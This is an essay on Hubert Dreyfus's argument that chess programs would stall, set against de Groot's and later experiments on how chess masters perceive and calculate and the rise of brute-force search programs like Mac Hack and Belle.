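# Hubert Dreyfus, de Groot's chess studies and the prediction that AI would stall

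## What Dreyfus argued about chess, and what he predicted

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and one of the earliest critics of artificial intelligence. He argued that strong chess players notice where on the board to look before they calculate anything, that digital computers could not do this, and that chess programs would therefore stall, along with the rest of the field. He first argued this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and then in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The book also drew on the work of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master who had asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. De Groot published that work in Dutch in 1946. The English edition, *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), ends with a new chapter he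 wrote in 1963, partly about machines that simulate thinking.

Both of Dreyfus's texts begin from a forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In a talk in November 1957, Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem in the same period. Dreyfus thought the chess forecast was wrong because chess programs faced a problem that more work of the same kind would not solve.

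### How a program chooses a move

The game tree of chess consists of every legal move a player has, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to the end of the game. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) estimates about 30 legal moves per position and about 40 moves for each side, which gives 30^80 continuations, a number with 119 digits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, arrived at a similar figure of 10^120 possible games. That is more than the number of atoms in the known universe, as the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's points out. The tree is so large because it grows exponentially, with each further move multiplying the number of positions by a roughly constant factor. Looking only two moves ahead for each side means considering about 800,000 positions.

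A chess program stops at some depth and scores each position it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that might add up the pieces (nine points for a Queen, one for a pawn) and the number of squares they can move to. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move, and takes the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Programmers call this procedure minimax. The Computer History Museum, in *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, describes the best approach to chess programming as minimax combined with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move. This saves work without changing the result, but the tree of possible moves still grows exponentially.

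Simon, Allen Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw wanted to prune much more of the search tree by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which moves a program should examine. One example is "Look at moves that defend an attacked piece." A heuristic can save an enormous amount of searching, but it can also make the program miss the winning move. The three men believed that people searched the tree too, but very selectively, using heuristics. To find these rules, Newell and Simon studied think-aloud protocols, written records of what a person says while working on a problem.

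### The undefended Rook

By the end of 1965, Simon's forecast had two years left and chess programs played badly. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that a machine now played poorly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one. This was a little harsh, because Newell and Simon mention a newer program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had sometimes done well against quite good players, although those players had started without a Queen or with a similar handicap. Poor play proves little by itself, and Dreyfus wanted to explain why the programs played poorly.

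Dreyfus argued that every heuristic then available either excluded some good moves or let the search tree grow unmanageably large. Newell had once suggested that the machine should occasionally consider Queen sacrifices at random, but a good player looks for one when the position calls for it. Simon was confident that the protocols of chess masters would eventually reveal the rules they use to recognize such positions, so Dreyfus took a protocol that Simon had quoted and asked his readers to notice how it begins.

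The player says he notices that an opposing Rook "is not defended" and that there must be some way to profit from this. He then calculates that if he pushes a certain pawn and the Bishop retreats, he can give check with his Queen and capture the Rook. Dreyfus calls the initial noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation, which goes through possible moves and replies one by one, "counting out".

In 1965 Dreyfus dismissed as "Impossible!" the idea that the player had also found the Rook by counting out, checking each enemy piece and its possible defenders until he hit on an undefended one. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before a move, and this player still needed many of those for the calculation that followed. By 1972 Dreyfus had dropped the word "Impossible!" and said only that such a check would "use up too many considerations".

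This step is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 100 counts positions that a player reaches by imagining moves, and seeing whether a piece has a defender requires no imagined moves. The opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and a computer can check them all in an instant. An undefended Rook must be among the easiest things on a chessboard to find by rule. Dreyfus may have sensed this, because in the 1965 paper he adds that locating the right area often takes more than spotting a Rook. A player may feel only that something interesting is going on in one corner, or that the opponent "looks weak over here", and Dreyfus's argument depends on cases like these.

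Later in the paper Dreyfus gives a reason why rules would handle them poorly. The word "danger" is an example. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks and defends it, whether capturing it would uncover a check or allow a forced mate, who is ahead, and who has the initiative. Some of these things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can settle for a crude definition, and the machine will play crudely, or can keep refining the definition until it becomes circular and the machine cannot play at all. A human player makes "danger" only as precise as the decision requires. If Dreyfus is right, a heuristic chess program would at that point be limited in principle.

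But a program can also escape the circle by playing the captures through and seeing who loses what. Newell and Simon's list of the standard parts of a chess program includes a rule that if a capture is possible, the program searches further before scoring the position. The definition of danger can then stay crude, because the search finds some of the dangers that the definition would otherwise have to cover. How many it can find depends on computing power, and Dreyfus's circle does not settle that question.

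### What lies on the fringe

To explain what drew the player's eye to the Rook, Dreyfus borrows an idea from the American psychologist and philosopher William James, who wrote of "the fringes of consciousness". Dreyfus uses "fringe consciousness" to mean a marginal awareness of things we aren't attending to, which shapes what we do attend to. His examples are a ticking clock that we notice only if it stops, and the other faces we are vaguely aware of when we search a crowd for a friend. He admits that neither example quite fits, because in both cases the person doesn't make positive use of what is on the fringe.

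To describe how a player notices part of the board, Dreyfus draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that the background of our attention changes how the thing in focus looks to us. To someone who knows a house, its front looks thicker than a mere façade because he is marginally aware of the house behind it. In the same way, Dreyfus says, cues from all over the chessboard stay on the fringe of the player's attention and make one sector look promising, dangerous or just worth examining. Dreyfus describes what noticing is like for the player but offers no mechanism for it.

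Simon had a natural reply, that the player does count out, but very fast and unconsciously. If unconscious counting is good enough to get through thousands of alternatives and arrive at the Rook, Dreyfus asks, why doesn't it continue until the best move pops into the player's mind, instead of giving way at that point to slow and awkward conscious calculation? And if it isn't good enough, what does the player gain by doing the same thing consciously? Dreyfus adds that even if hidden counting did take place, someone would have to explain how its results turn into the feeling that one part of the board is interesting, and he complains that nobody in the field had tried.

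This argument works fairly well against unconscious *counting*, but it depends on both stages being the same process. If the unconscious stage is quick at suggesting but poor at checking, and conscious calculation is slow but reliable, it makes sense to switch to conscious calculation at the Rook. Dreyfus could accept this, since he concludes that the unconscious process "differs from counting out". But a computer can still run a process that differs from counting out. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that his questions do not prove unconscious processing to be "nondigital", but said they put the burden of proof on people who claim that it is digital.

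Dreyfus needs a further premise to get from "people do not count out" to "computers will fall behind". He held that a digital computer deals only in discrete, fully explicit items of information, so nothing can be on the fringe for a computer. In 1965 he granted a possible exception, that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including the brain. He set this aside on practical grounds, because nobody knew the equations that describe the brain and solving them would take far too long. An endnote in the 1972 book mentions another exception, the theoretical possibility that a neural net (a network of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) could learn if it were complex enough.

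### Twenty-six thousand against two hundred

By 1972 Dreyfus had added a numerical comparison to the Rook example. Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, once calculated for fifteen minutes in a difficult tournament position and considered 26,000 alternatives. A person can consider 100, or possibly 200. Dreyfus does not deny that Mac Hack found an excellent move. He says its quality is irrelevant, and that a gap this large suggests people are doing something other than considering alternatives.

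His opponents agreed with him on this much. Newell and Simon had written eight years earlier that programs which search thousands of positions are "almost certainly proceeding quite differently from humans". They estimated that people search about 100 positions, and at most 200. The two sides disagreed about whether better heuristics could cut the search from 26,000 positions to 200 without making the play worse.

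Simon could point to a program he had helped to write, which looked for forced checkmates. In one position from a real game, it found a mate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. Its most important rule was to try first the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. Dreyfus objected that the program worked only with continuing checks, where there are few relevant moves, and that Simon was not justified in generalising from this to the middle of an ordinary game. The objection is fair, but in this one kind of position a simple rule did what Dreyfus said no known heuristic could do for chess as a whole.

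### How de Groot came into it

Dreyfus's 1965 paper did not take the contrast between seeing and calculating from de Groot's experiments. None of the 43 entries in its bibliography is by de Groot. The bibliography includes Polanyi but also omits James, whom the text names. The Rook protocol comes from *Computer Simulation of Human Thinking*, a paper Newell and Simon published in 1961.

Dreyfus also does not present the speaker as a master. He calls him "our subject" and gives neither a name nor a playing strength. A reader can miss this because the sentence before the question about the Rook concerns the performance of chess masters. Nothing the player says requires unusual skill, and club players often notice undefended Rooks. So the 1965 argument rests on one player's report of his thoughts and on an appeal to what attention is generally like. It does not compare strong players with weak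 ones.

De Groot supplies that comparison in 1972, and each time Dreyfus quotes him at second hand.

Dreyfus quotes de Groot's memory test from Newell and Simon's 1964 paper. De Groot showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it. A grandmaster did so perfectly, and weaker players did worse. De Groot took this as a sign that perception matters a good deal in very strong play. Dreyfus argues that Newell and Simon's own account of master play should have made them pessimistic about building a machine that could play at that level. The protocol they were studying held no direct evidence about perception, so they called it only a "possibly important aspect" of the game and did not pursue it.

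Dreyfus takes the finding that grandmasters search no more than weaker players from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess master who wrote about de Groot in the magazine *Psychology Today* in 1967. In Hearst's summary, grandmasters consider no more moves than experts or lesser masters and look no further ahead, but they can see the core of the problem at once. This is the most useful of the borrowings, because it identifies the zeroing in that Dreyfus had found in a single protocol as what separates the best players from the merely good. Dreyfus does not discuss the fact that de Groot's subjects were all people who searched about equally little. Comparing them can show that search is not what makes one person better than another, but not how well something would play if it searched a thousand times as much.

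Hearst is also the source for de Groot's opinion of the programs. In 1964 de Groot called them very poor players and said, "I do not have much hope for substantial improvement in the future." Hearst added that Mac Hack's recent results gave de Groot no reason to change his mind. Dreyfus cites de Groot's remark twice. It carries some weight because de Groot knew both chess and the psychology of chess, but it was a judgement about the programs of the early 1960s, not an experimental finding.

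### The wording of the forecast

In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus sorts intelligent activities into four kinds. Rote association, such as learning nonsense syllables, needs no grasp of meaning. Simple-formal activities, such as tic-tac-toe, have exact rules and few enough possibilities for a machine to calculate them. Non-formal activities, such as understanding ordinary language or guessing riddles, have no exact rules. He calls chess and go complex-formal because their rules are exact but the tree of possible moves is too large to search completely. He expected machines to keep advancing in simple-formal activities but to make little progress in complex-formal ones.

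Dreyfus argues that a programmer who cannot search the whole tree of moves borrows procedures from the way people handle informal matters, such as judging a position as a whole. These procedures work for people, he says, because people have fringe consciousness and related abilities. In a machine without those abilities, he writes, the attempt to treat a complex-formal system as if it were non-formal "is doomed to failure". He is criticising one way of programming chess, which imitates human judgement with heuristics, and is not claiming that no machine will ever play well.

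The paper also makes broader claims. Dreyfus says that progress in game playing, problem solving and language translation "awaits a breakthrough in pattern ...", the other area of AI he surveys. In his summary, he writes that significant developments in both the non-formal and the complex-formal areas must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the human brain is the only existing prototype. He also writes that there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot, because heuristics discard some combinations that a person might consider.

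He takes some of this back on the next page. He says the objection is "only a practical" one for a finite game with exact rules, since a machine could in principle calculate the whole maze. He also asks whether the speed and accuracy of computers might let them "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant methods. He answers that only experiments can settle this, though the recent slowdown suggests that the boundary may be near. He has no doubt that a player who zeroed in for himself and then had a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent".

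The 1972 book keeps chess in the complex-formal class and has the same mixture of confidence and caution. Dreyfus writes that Mac Hack had improved gradually but seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He thought heuristic programming in areas like chess was "bound, sooner or later, to run into difficulties", but how far it could go before then was "an empirical question". In his view, the programs needed some counterpart to the master's way of seeing the board in terms of promising and threatening areas, and he doubted that adding ever more specific bits of chess knowledge would provide it.

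Dreyfus predicted a stall, but gave no date or playing strength for it. In 1972 he repeated that chess is "decidable in principle" by counting out all the moves and replies. This admission does not seem to weaken his argument, since no computer will ever get through 10^120 games. But a program could examine a hundred million positions, far more than the 200 a person considers and far fewer than a complete search would require. Whether such a program would still lose to a master depends on how much stronger a program becomes as it searches more, and Dreyfus had no estimate of that.

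## What experiments on chess players show

De Groot began his experiments in 1938, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and a tournament player. He wanted to know why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. His 22 subjects included six grandmasters, among them the world champion, Alexander Alekhine, and a former champion, Max Euwe. The others were four Dutch masters, two Dutch women's champions, five strong Amsterdam players whom he classed as experts, and five weaker club players. He ran some sessions on the ships that took players to and from a tournament in Buenos Aires in 1939.

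In each session, de Groot set up a position, usually from a real game, and asked the player to choose a move as he would in a tournament while saying everything that came into his head. De Groot wanted the false starts as much as the good ideas. He had no tape recorder, so he wrote it all down by hand. The session ended only when the player moved a piece, which took about a quarter of an hour on average.

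Nineteen of the players saw the position de Groot called A, from a game he had played in 1936. White has 56 legal moves, and one of them, a Bishop capturing a Knight in the centre, wins by force. De Groot thought the main difficulty for weaker players was taking this move seriously at all, because it gives up a strong attacking Bishop for a Knight.

### Keres finds a move

The grandmaster Paul Keres spent six minutes on position A. He first asked himself which side was better off and found it hard to say. Then he asked what he could capture. He considered a quick attack near the enemy King, dropped it, and calculated three moves ahead from a Knight capture that seemed to win a piece. After a pause, he noticed that Black was attacking one of his pawns. He didn't mention the winning Bishop capture until after that, and his first verdict on it was "Nothing special."

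Keres decided to calculate the capture anyway. Recapturing with the Knight would lose Black a piece, and recapturing with the Bishop would allow White a strong Knight move, so Black had to recapture with a pawn. Keres then imagined moving his Queen across, a reply by Black, and a Knight move of his own. He judged that White would probably win from there, and he played the capture.

This record contains both zeroing in and counting out, but not in the order Dreyfus gave them. Keres notices something at the start, when the Bishop capture occurs to him for no reason he mentions, and again at the end, when he looks at an imagined position and sees that it is good. In between, he calculates, and the calculation changes his mind about the move. Alekhine's protocol fits Dreyfus's account better. Alekhine examines the same capture first and calls it "the one enticing move" before he checks three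 others.

One of the five experts spent 22 minutes on the position. He kept coming back to the winning capture and said he didn't know why he clung to it. He found Keres's Queen move but decided that Black could defend against it, and eventually played a quiet Bishop retreat. He had zeroed in on the right move but lacked Keres's judgement of the position it led to.

De Groot compared the experts with five of the grandmasters on this position:

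| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest line, counting each side's moves separately | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Players who chose the winning move | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The grandmasters chose far better moves without searching noticeably more. But the averages come from ten people and one position, and individual results varied widely. Euwe mentioned 76 moves, and without him the grandmasters' average falls to about 25, below the experts' average. Such data can make a huge difference in search look unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

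Players also kept returning to moves they had already examined. Across 46 protocols, they averaged about nine fresh starts but only four or five different first moves. De Groot called this progressive deepening. He thought a player returns to a move because his idea of the problem has changed, so he has a different question to ask about it.

### What a master sees in five seconds

De Groot concluded that masters have an advantage because experience lets them recognise the kind of position and how to play it. If so, the advantage should appear within seconds of seeing a position. In 1944 he tested this by showing four players positions, mostly for two to ten seconds each, and asking them to reproduce each one from memory.

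Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot himself each scored 93 per cent, an expert 68 per cent and a weaker club player 51 per cent. Euwe reproduced only five of the 14 without mistakes, whereas in the summary that Dreyfus quoted from Newell and Simon, a grandmaster reproduces the position perfectly. There was only one player at each level, and de Groot had designed the test, although his wife ran his sessions and a colleague had picked the positions. Still, the two masters scored much higher than the other two players, even though the weaker players had slightly longer to look.

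Euwe's comments are more striking than his score. After seeing one crowded position for five seconds, he reported that White had a strong attack, that Black was two pieces ahead, and that one capture deserved consideration. That capture was the only winning move. De Groot had asked the players to spend about half a minute organising their memories before they spoke, so Euwe had longer than five seconds to think. Even so, his comments are a very good example of the zeroing in that Dreyfus described.

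De Groot explained it differently from Dreyfus. He took his theory from the psychologist Otto Selz, who described thinking as an ordered series of operations, in which a person applies one method after another to a problem. De Groot set out to test whether this theory could describe a chess player's thought without gaps. In the chapter he added in 1963, he called the idea "an indispensable working hypothesis" for simulating thought on a computer and extended it to perception. He also praised Newell and Simon for comparing their programs with the protocols of real people.

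De Groot's views support Dreyfus only in part. De Groot doubted that anyone could create a master by programming, but he thought the difficulty lay in storing a master's experience and retrieving the right part of it. He advised programmers to have a program look at the position, set itself a goal, search a little, and then revise the goal based on what it found. Dreyfus's argument required that no series of operations could reproduce a master's perception, and de Groot's experiments were not designed to show that.

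### Fifty thousand patterns

Simon and the psychologist William Chase later studied perception, which Simon and Newell had put aside. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated de Groot's memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They showed each player middle-game positions of about 25 pieces for five seconds at a time. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four.

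They then used boards with the pieces placed at random. Now playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master had remembered more of the real positions because they were of a kind he knew, not simply because he had a better memory. Later experiments have qualified this result slightly. Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who worked with both Simon and de Groot, points out in *Expert memory* (1998) that strong players do keep some advantage on random boards.

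To find out what the players were remembering, Chase and Simon also had them copy positions that stayed in view, and recorded which pieces they placed after each glance. Players placed a few pieces quickly and then paused. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as one unit. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing four or five pieces in each chunk.

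They wrote, in words Dreyfus might have used, that a player comes to reach by "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" what he once worked out by slow, conscious reasoning. But they expected a computer to be able to do this too. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program, MAPP, that tested features of a position one after another until it arrived at a stored chunk. It remembered positions better than good club players but worse than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. From its performance, they estimated that a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. In the full theory, a chunk is also the first half of a rule of the form "if this pattern is on the board, consider that move".

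Chunks directly answer Dreyfus's complaint that nobody had explained how unconscious processing could make one part of the board interesting. A chunk brings a move to mind, and the player's attention follows. The weakness is that the MAPP program only rebuilt positions and did not choose moves. Dennis Holding, a psychologist who thought search mattered more, objected that chunks are too small to guide a player's choice of move, and it is hard to see how four or five pieces could be enough in a position with 25. Gobet replies in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that common chunks grow into larger patterns, which he calls templates. In his model, a grandmaster with 150,000 chunks gets 62 per cent of the moves he considers from templates, 23 per cent from chunks and the rest from general rules of thumb. Nobody has measured these predicted figures in a player.

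### Do masters really search no more?

Several psychologists have since tested the claim Dreyfus took from Hearst, that grandmasters search no more than lesser players. *Chess players' thinking revisited* (Gobet, 1998) repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, including four international masters (the rank below grandmaster) and eight masters. According to the Chess.com article *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, the stronger players' lines were deeper on average, but their deepest lines were no deeper than those of weaker players, and they did not examine more positions in total.

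In 2004 Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet used much more complicated positions. This time stronger players searched more and deeper, and some of the totals were ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that strong players rely mostly on recognition in simple positions or when they are short of time, but search extensively in complicated positions when they have plenty of time. The psychologist Neil Charness had already found in 1981 that strong players can sometimes choose the best move in under ten seconds with hardly any search.

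In *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) replicated de Groot's study by having six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five good club players think aloud. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and everyone searched much faster than the players in older studies. Connors and colleagues still thought their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

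The finding that Dreyfus borrowed holds roughly for the kind of position de Groot used but fails for harder ones. When recognition is not enough, the best players are also better at calculating. This doesn't mean that people play by brute calculation, since even a tenfold increase leaves a grandmaster considering far fewer than Mac Hack's 26,000 alternatives.

### The move that pops into the master's head

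In 1986 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, proposed that people acquire a skill in five stages. A chess novice follows strict rules, such as exchanging pieces whenever the point values favour it. An advanced beginner learns maxims that depend on the situation, such as avoiding a cramped pawn structure. A competent player makes a plan and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. A proficient player sees immediately that it is time to attack the king but has to work out how, while an expert immediately sees the move as well.

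Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, write that for a chess master "the right move just pops into his head". They see no reason to think that this involves the beginner's rules or any others. In their view, practice changes the connections between the player's nerve cells in ways that nobody can describe as applying a theory of chess.

They knew that Simon had also changed his view and now explained expertise by tens of thousands of remembered cases. They asked how a player with such a memory would find the case most like the present position, and how the player would choose when two similar cases suggested different moves. They also thought this process would be too slow to explain an expert's almost instant response, and they pointed out that artificial neural networks learn without storing each experience separately.

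These are good questions about a memory for whole situations. They are weaker objections to chunks, because MAPP's series of feature tests defines what counts as similar. Chunks could still give conflicting suggestions, but a player could choose between them by calculating, as de Groot's players appear to do for much of their time. The point about neural networks has held up, since a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, does not look moves up in a list of chunks.

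The Dreyfus brothers had a master play fast chess while adding numbers, to show that masters can do without calculation. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus (1998) said that a grandmaster can play good chess even when a parallel mathematical task blocks his reasoning. The test suggests that conscious deliberation is not necessary for respectable play. But "good chess" is too vague to show how much weaker the master played than in his own fast games without the arithmetic. Adding numbers may also leave some unconscious calculation of moves undisturbed.

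Better figures come from tournaments. Eliot Hearst, whose article Dreyfus had relied on, and Christopher Chabris used a chess program to count blunders by top grandmasters, defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. In classical games, with about three minutes a move, the players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves. In rapid games, with less than thirty seconds a move, they made 6.85. In games played at about the same speed as rapid but without sight of the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

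Chabris and Hearst took the substantial loss of quality they saw in rapid games as evidence that calculation matters more than Simon had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, which he thought a small increase if most of their strength came from search. He also pointed out that a count of blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters. Without figures for weaker players, he added, nobody can say whether the increase is large.

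Gobet is right that these data cannot rank recognition against calculation, but they are stronger evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' account. If the right move simply came to a grandmaster, an extra two and a half minutes would help him little, yet grandmasters made roughly a quarter fewer blunders with the extra time. De Groot's grandmasters also took nearly ten minutes over position A and considered four first moves on average. The brothers could reply that their account covers situations similar to ones the expert has met before, whereas de Groot's players faced an unfamiliar one. That is a fair defence, but it means the account does not cover a good part of what happens in serious games.

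The new account of expertise also undermines Dreyfus's early argument that unconscious counting, if it worked, would continue past the undefended Rook to the best move, because by 1992 he believed that the best move does pop up for a master. If he replied that the player in the Rook example was not a master, his argument would apply only to lesser players, while Simon's forecast was about the world champion. Dreyfus needed another argument to rule out hidden computation in masters, and the brothers conceded that the theory of unconscious rules was "not provably mistaken".

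### What a player can report

Thinking aloud gives good evidence of which moves a player considered, in what order, and when he changed his mind. De Groot argued that this is enough to refute a theory. If a program goes through its steps in one order and most people report the opposite order, the program is wrong as an account of human thought, however well it plays.

Thinking aloud is much poorer evidence about how a move came to mind. De Groot thought that chess players do most of their thinking without words and have to translate it as they speak. His notes average two and a half typed lines a minute. Chase and Simon thought a player's perception of the board was too fast for him to describe accurately and that he probably couldn't observe it by introspection, so they timed pauses instead of asking questions.

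Reuben Fine, one of the six grandmasters, later suggested to de Groot that a master makes many rapid calculations that he has no time to report or even remember. De Groot accepted this only in part. He was inclined to believe a player who said he had not looked at a move. But he allowed that some of what players report as "seen" may come from very fast calculation, and he thought it "hard, if not impossible" to tell seeing from calculating. His example was a player who sees at once that he cannot take a pawn because it has enough defenders. Dreyfus's player, who noticed that a Rook was undefended, may likewise have had no way of knowing how he noticed it.

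## How search programs became champions

Richard Greenblatt began writing Mac Hack at MIT in late 1966, after he saw a printout of another program's analysis and was horrified by the play. That program searched the four most promising moves at the first two levels of the game tree, then three, then two, and finally only one. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he explains that a program's guess about the best move is very unreliable, and that searching only one move adds "almost pure noise".

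Mac Hack searched more widely. Its plausible-move generator ranked the legal moves by factors such as which squares each side controlled and which pieces were under attack. In tournaments the program examined the top 15 moves, the top 15 replies to each, and then the top 9, 9 and 7 at the next three levels. That makes 127,575 lines before pruning. At the end of a line it kept playing captures until the exchanges were over.

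In *Mac Hack VI competes* (Krakauer, 2010), a witness who followed the games from the laboratory remembers a strong player spotting a forced checkmate that began with a Queen sacrifice. The program's plausible-move generator had ranked the sacrifice last among the legal moves. Mac Hack played it anyway, because it gave check and Greenblatt had made the program examine every check. Dreyfus had said that a good player looks for a Queen sacrifice when the position calls for it. Mac Hack found one by using a crude rule, without any sense of what the position called for, although the rule would have missed a sacrifice that didn't give check.

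In January 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play in a human tournament. It lost four games and drew one. A chess magazine called its play "extremely erratic" and gave it a provisional rating of 1239, in a report reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2017). On this rating scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has very little chance of winning.

Accounts of the later tournaments conflict. Greenblatt remembers one win in the second and three in the third, while the Chess.com writer billwall, in *MacHack Attack*, counts only three wins in all of 1967, against twelve losses and three draws. He puts Mac Hack's rating at 1493 at the end of that year and 1529 a year later, about average for the United States Chess Federation. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called Mac Hack the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game.

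### Dreyfus plays the machine

Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack in 1967. He had a chance to win its Queen, but the program kept giving check until it could force an exchange of Queens, and it later checkmated his King in the middle of the board. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers".

A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves alongside a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, that no chess program "can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about the sentence, which begins with "Still" and so refers to the programs that existed when he wrote it. But he had used their weakness as evidence that the field was stagnating, and that evidence was out of date within about a year.

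The game shows nothing about how a program would do against a master. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner.

In the version of the story that soon became popular, Dreyfus declared that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, then lost to a computer himself. Billwall repeats the claim, and CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history of the program, says he doubted that a computer could beat "even a child". Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, trace the legend to a sentence in Dreyfus's 1965 paper about the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which had lost to a ten-year-old in October 1960. Dreyfus was reporting one game and made no claim about what later programs could do against children.

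### Checkers and chess

Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who says he arranged the game, wrote a long reply to Dreyfus the following January. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is often abusive, but its pages on checkers contain the best early objection to Dreyfus's argument about chess.

Dreyfus had to explain why a program by Arthur Samuel played checkers well enough to beat a former Connecticut champion. Samuel's program searched the game tree without using heuristics to discard moves. Dreyfus wrote that checkers has only two kinds of move, that players must capture when they can, and that pieces block one another. He concluded that a program could explore every possibility "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". He thought this was impossible in chess.

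Papert checked the arithmetic. A checkers position has about seven legal moves and a chess position about 30. Searching every line of checkers twenty moves ahead would mean examining about 80 quadrillion positions (seven multiplied by itself twenty times), which would take a computer some 2,500 years at a million positions a second. Checkers programs could follow a line for twenty moves only when nearly every move was forced, and chess has forced lines too. So Samuel's program was playing well without searching anywhere near the end of the game. Papert saw no reason why a chess program couldn't do the same, given enough computing power.

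He complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, and that his theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had a partial answer. He wrote that the difference in degree between simple and complex games "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind". This fairly described the computers of 1965, but what is practical depends on the computer, and Dreyfus gave no reason to think that faster machines would not move the boundary between the two kinds of game.

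Papert was too optimistic about how quickly chess programs would improve. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Greenblatt recalls that Papert took the other side of the bet.

### Why the programs did not saturate

In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have reached a point of saturation. This is consistent with its rating, which had risen by only 36 points in 1968. But Greenblatt says that after 1967 or 1968 he worked on the program only occasionally, because he was busy with other things. Programs usually stop improving when their authors stop working on them, so Mac Hack's plateau is not good evidence of a limit on digital computers.

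The next big improvement came when programmers stopped trying to make programs select moves as people do. David Slate and Larry Atkin, at Northwestern University, had written Chess 3.6, which picked out a few promising moves at each level, much like Mac Hack. In an account quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they compare it to a dinosaur about to become extinct. They replaced it with Chess 4.0, which examined every legal move down to a chosen depth.

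Alpha-beta pruning made this affordable, because the program could skip the remaining replies to any move it already knew to be worse than another.

With 35 legal moves in each position and a search eight half-moves deep, four for each side, the full tree has 35^8 end positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta at its best has to examine

35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249

of them, about 3 million. To show that a move is good enough, the program must consider every reply the opponent could make, but it needs only one good answer to each reply. The tree therefore branches fully at four of the eight levels instead of all eight. The program has to do this once to show that the position is worth at least a certain score and once to show that it is worth no more. The two searches share one line, which is why the formula subtracts one.

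A program reaches this minimum only if it always examines the best move first, which would require having the answer in advance. In practice it uses heuristics to guess which move is best. Dreyfus had said that every available heuristic either excluded some good moves or risked exponential growth, and this is true of heuristics that discard moves. When a program uses them only to decide which moves to examine first, a bad guess slows the search but cannot make it miss a move within the depth it searches. The tree still grows exponentially, but much more slowly. Greenblatt estimated that with alpha-beta each further half-move multiplied the work by about six, instead of 36.

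Dreyfus himself had noted in a footnote to his 1965 paper that wherever anyone had compared heuristic programs with non-heuristic ones, including in chess, the non-heuristic programs had done as well or better. He meant this as a criticism of heuristics, but it was also a reason to wonder how well a program without them would play on a much faster computer.

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, played versions of Belle against one another that differed only in how many half-moves they looked ahead. Each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points, enough for the deeper version to score about three points out of four, although the gain shrank as the search got deeper. Matches between near-copies of one program probably exaggerate the advantage, because the deeper version searches everything its opponent does and a little more. Even so, the matches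 showed no sign of the stall that Dreyfus expected.

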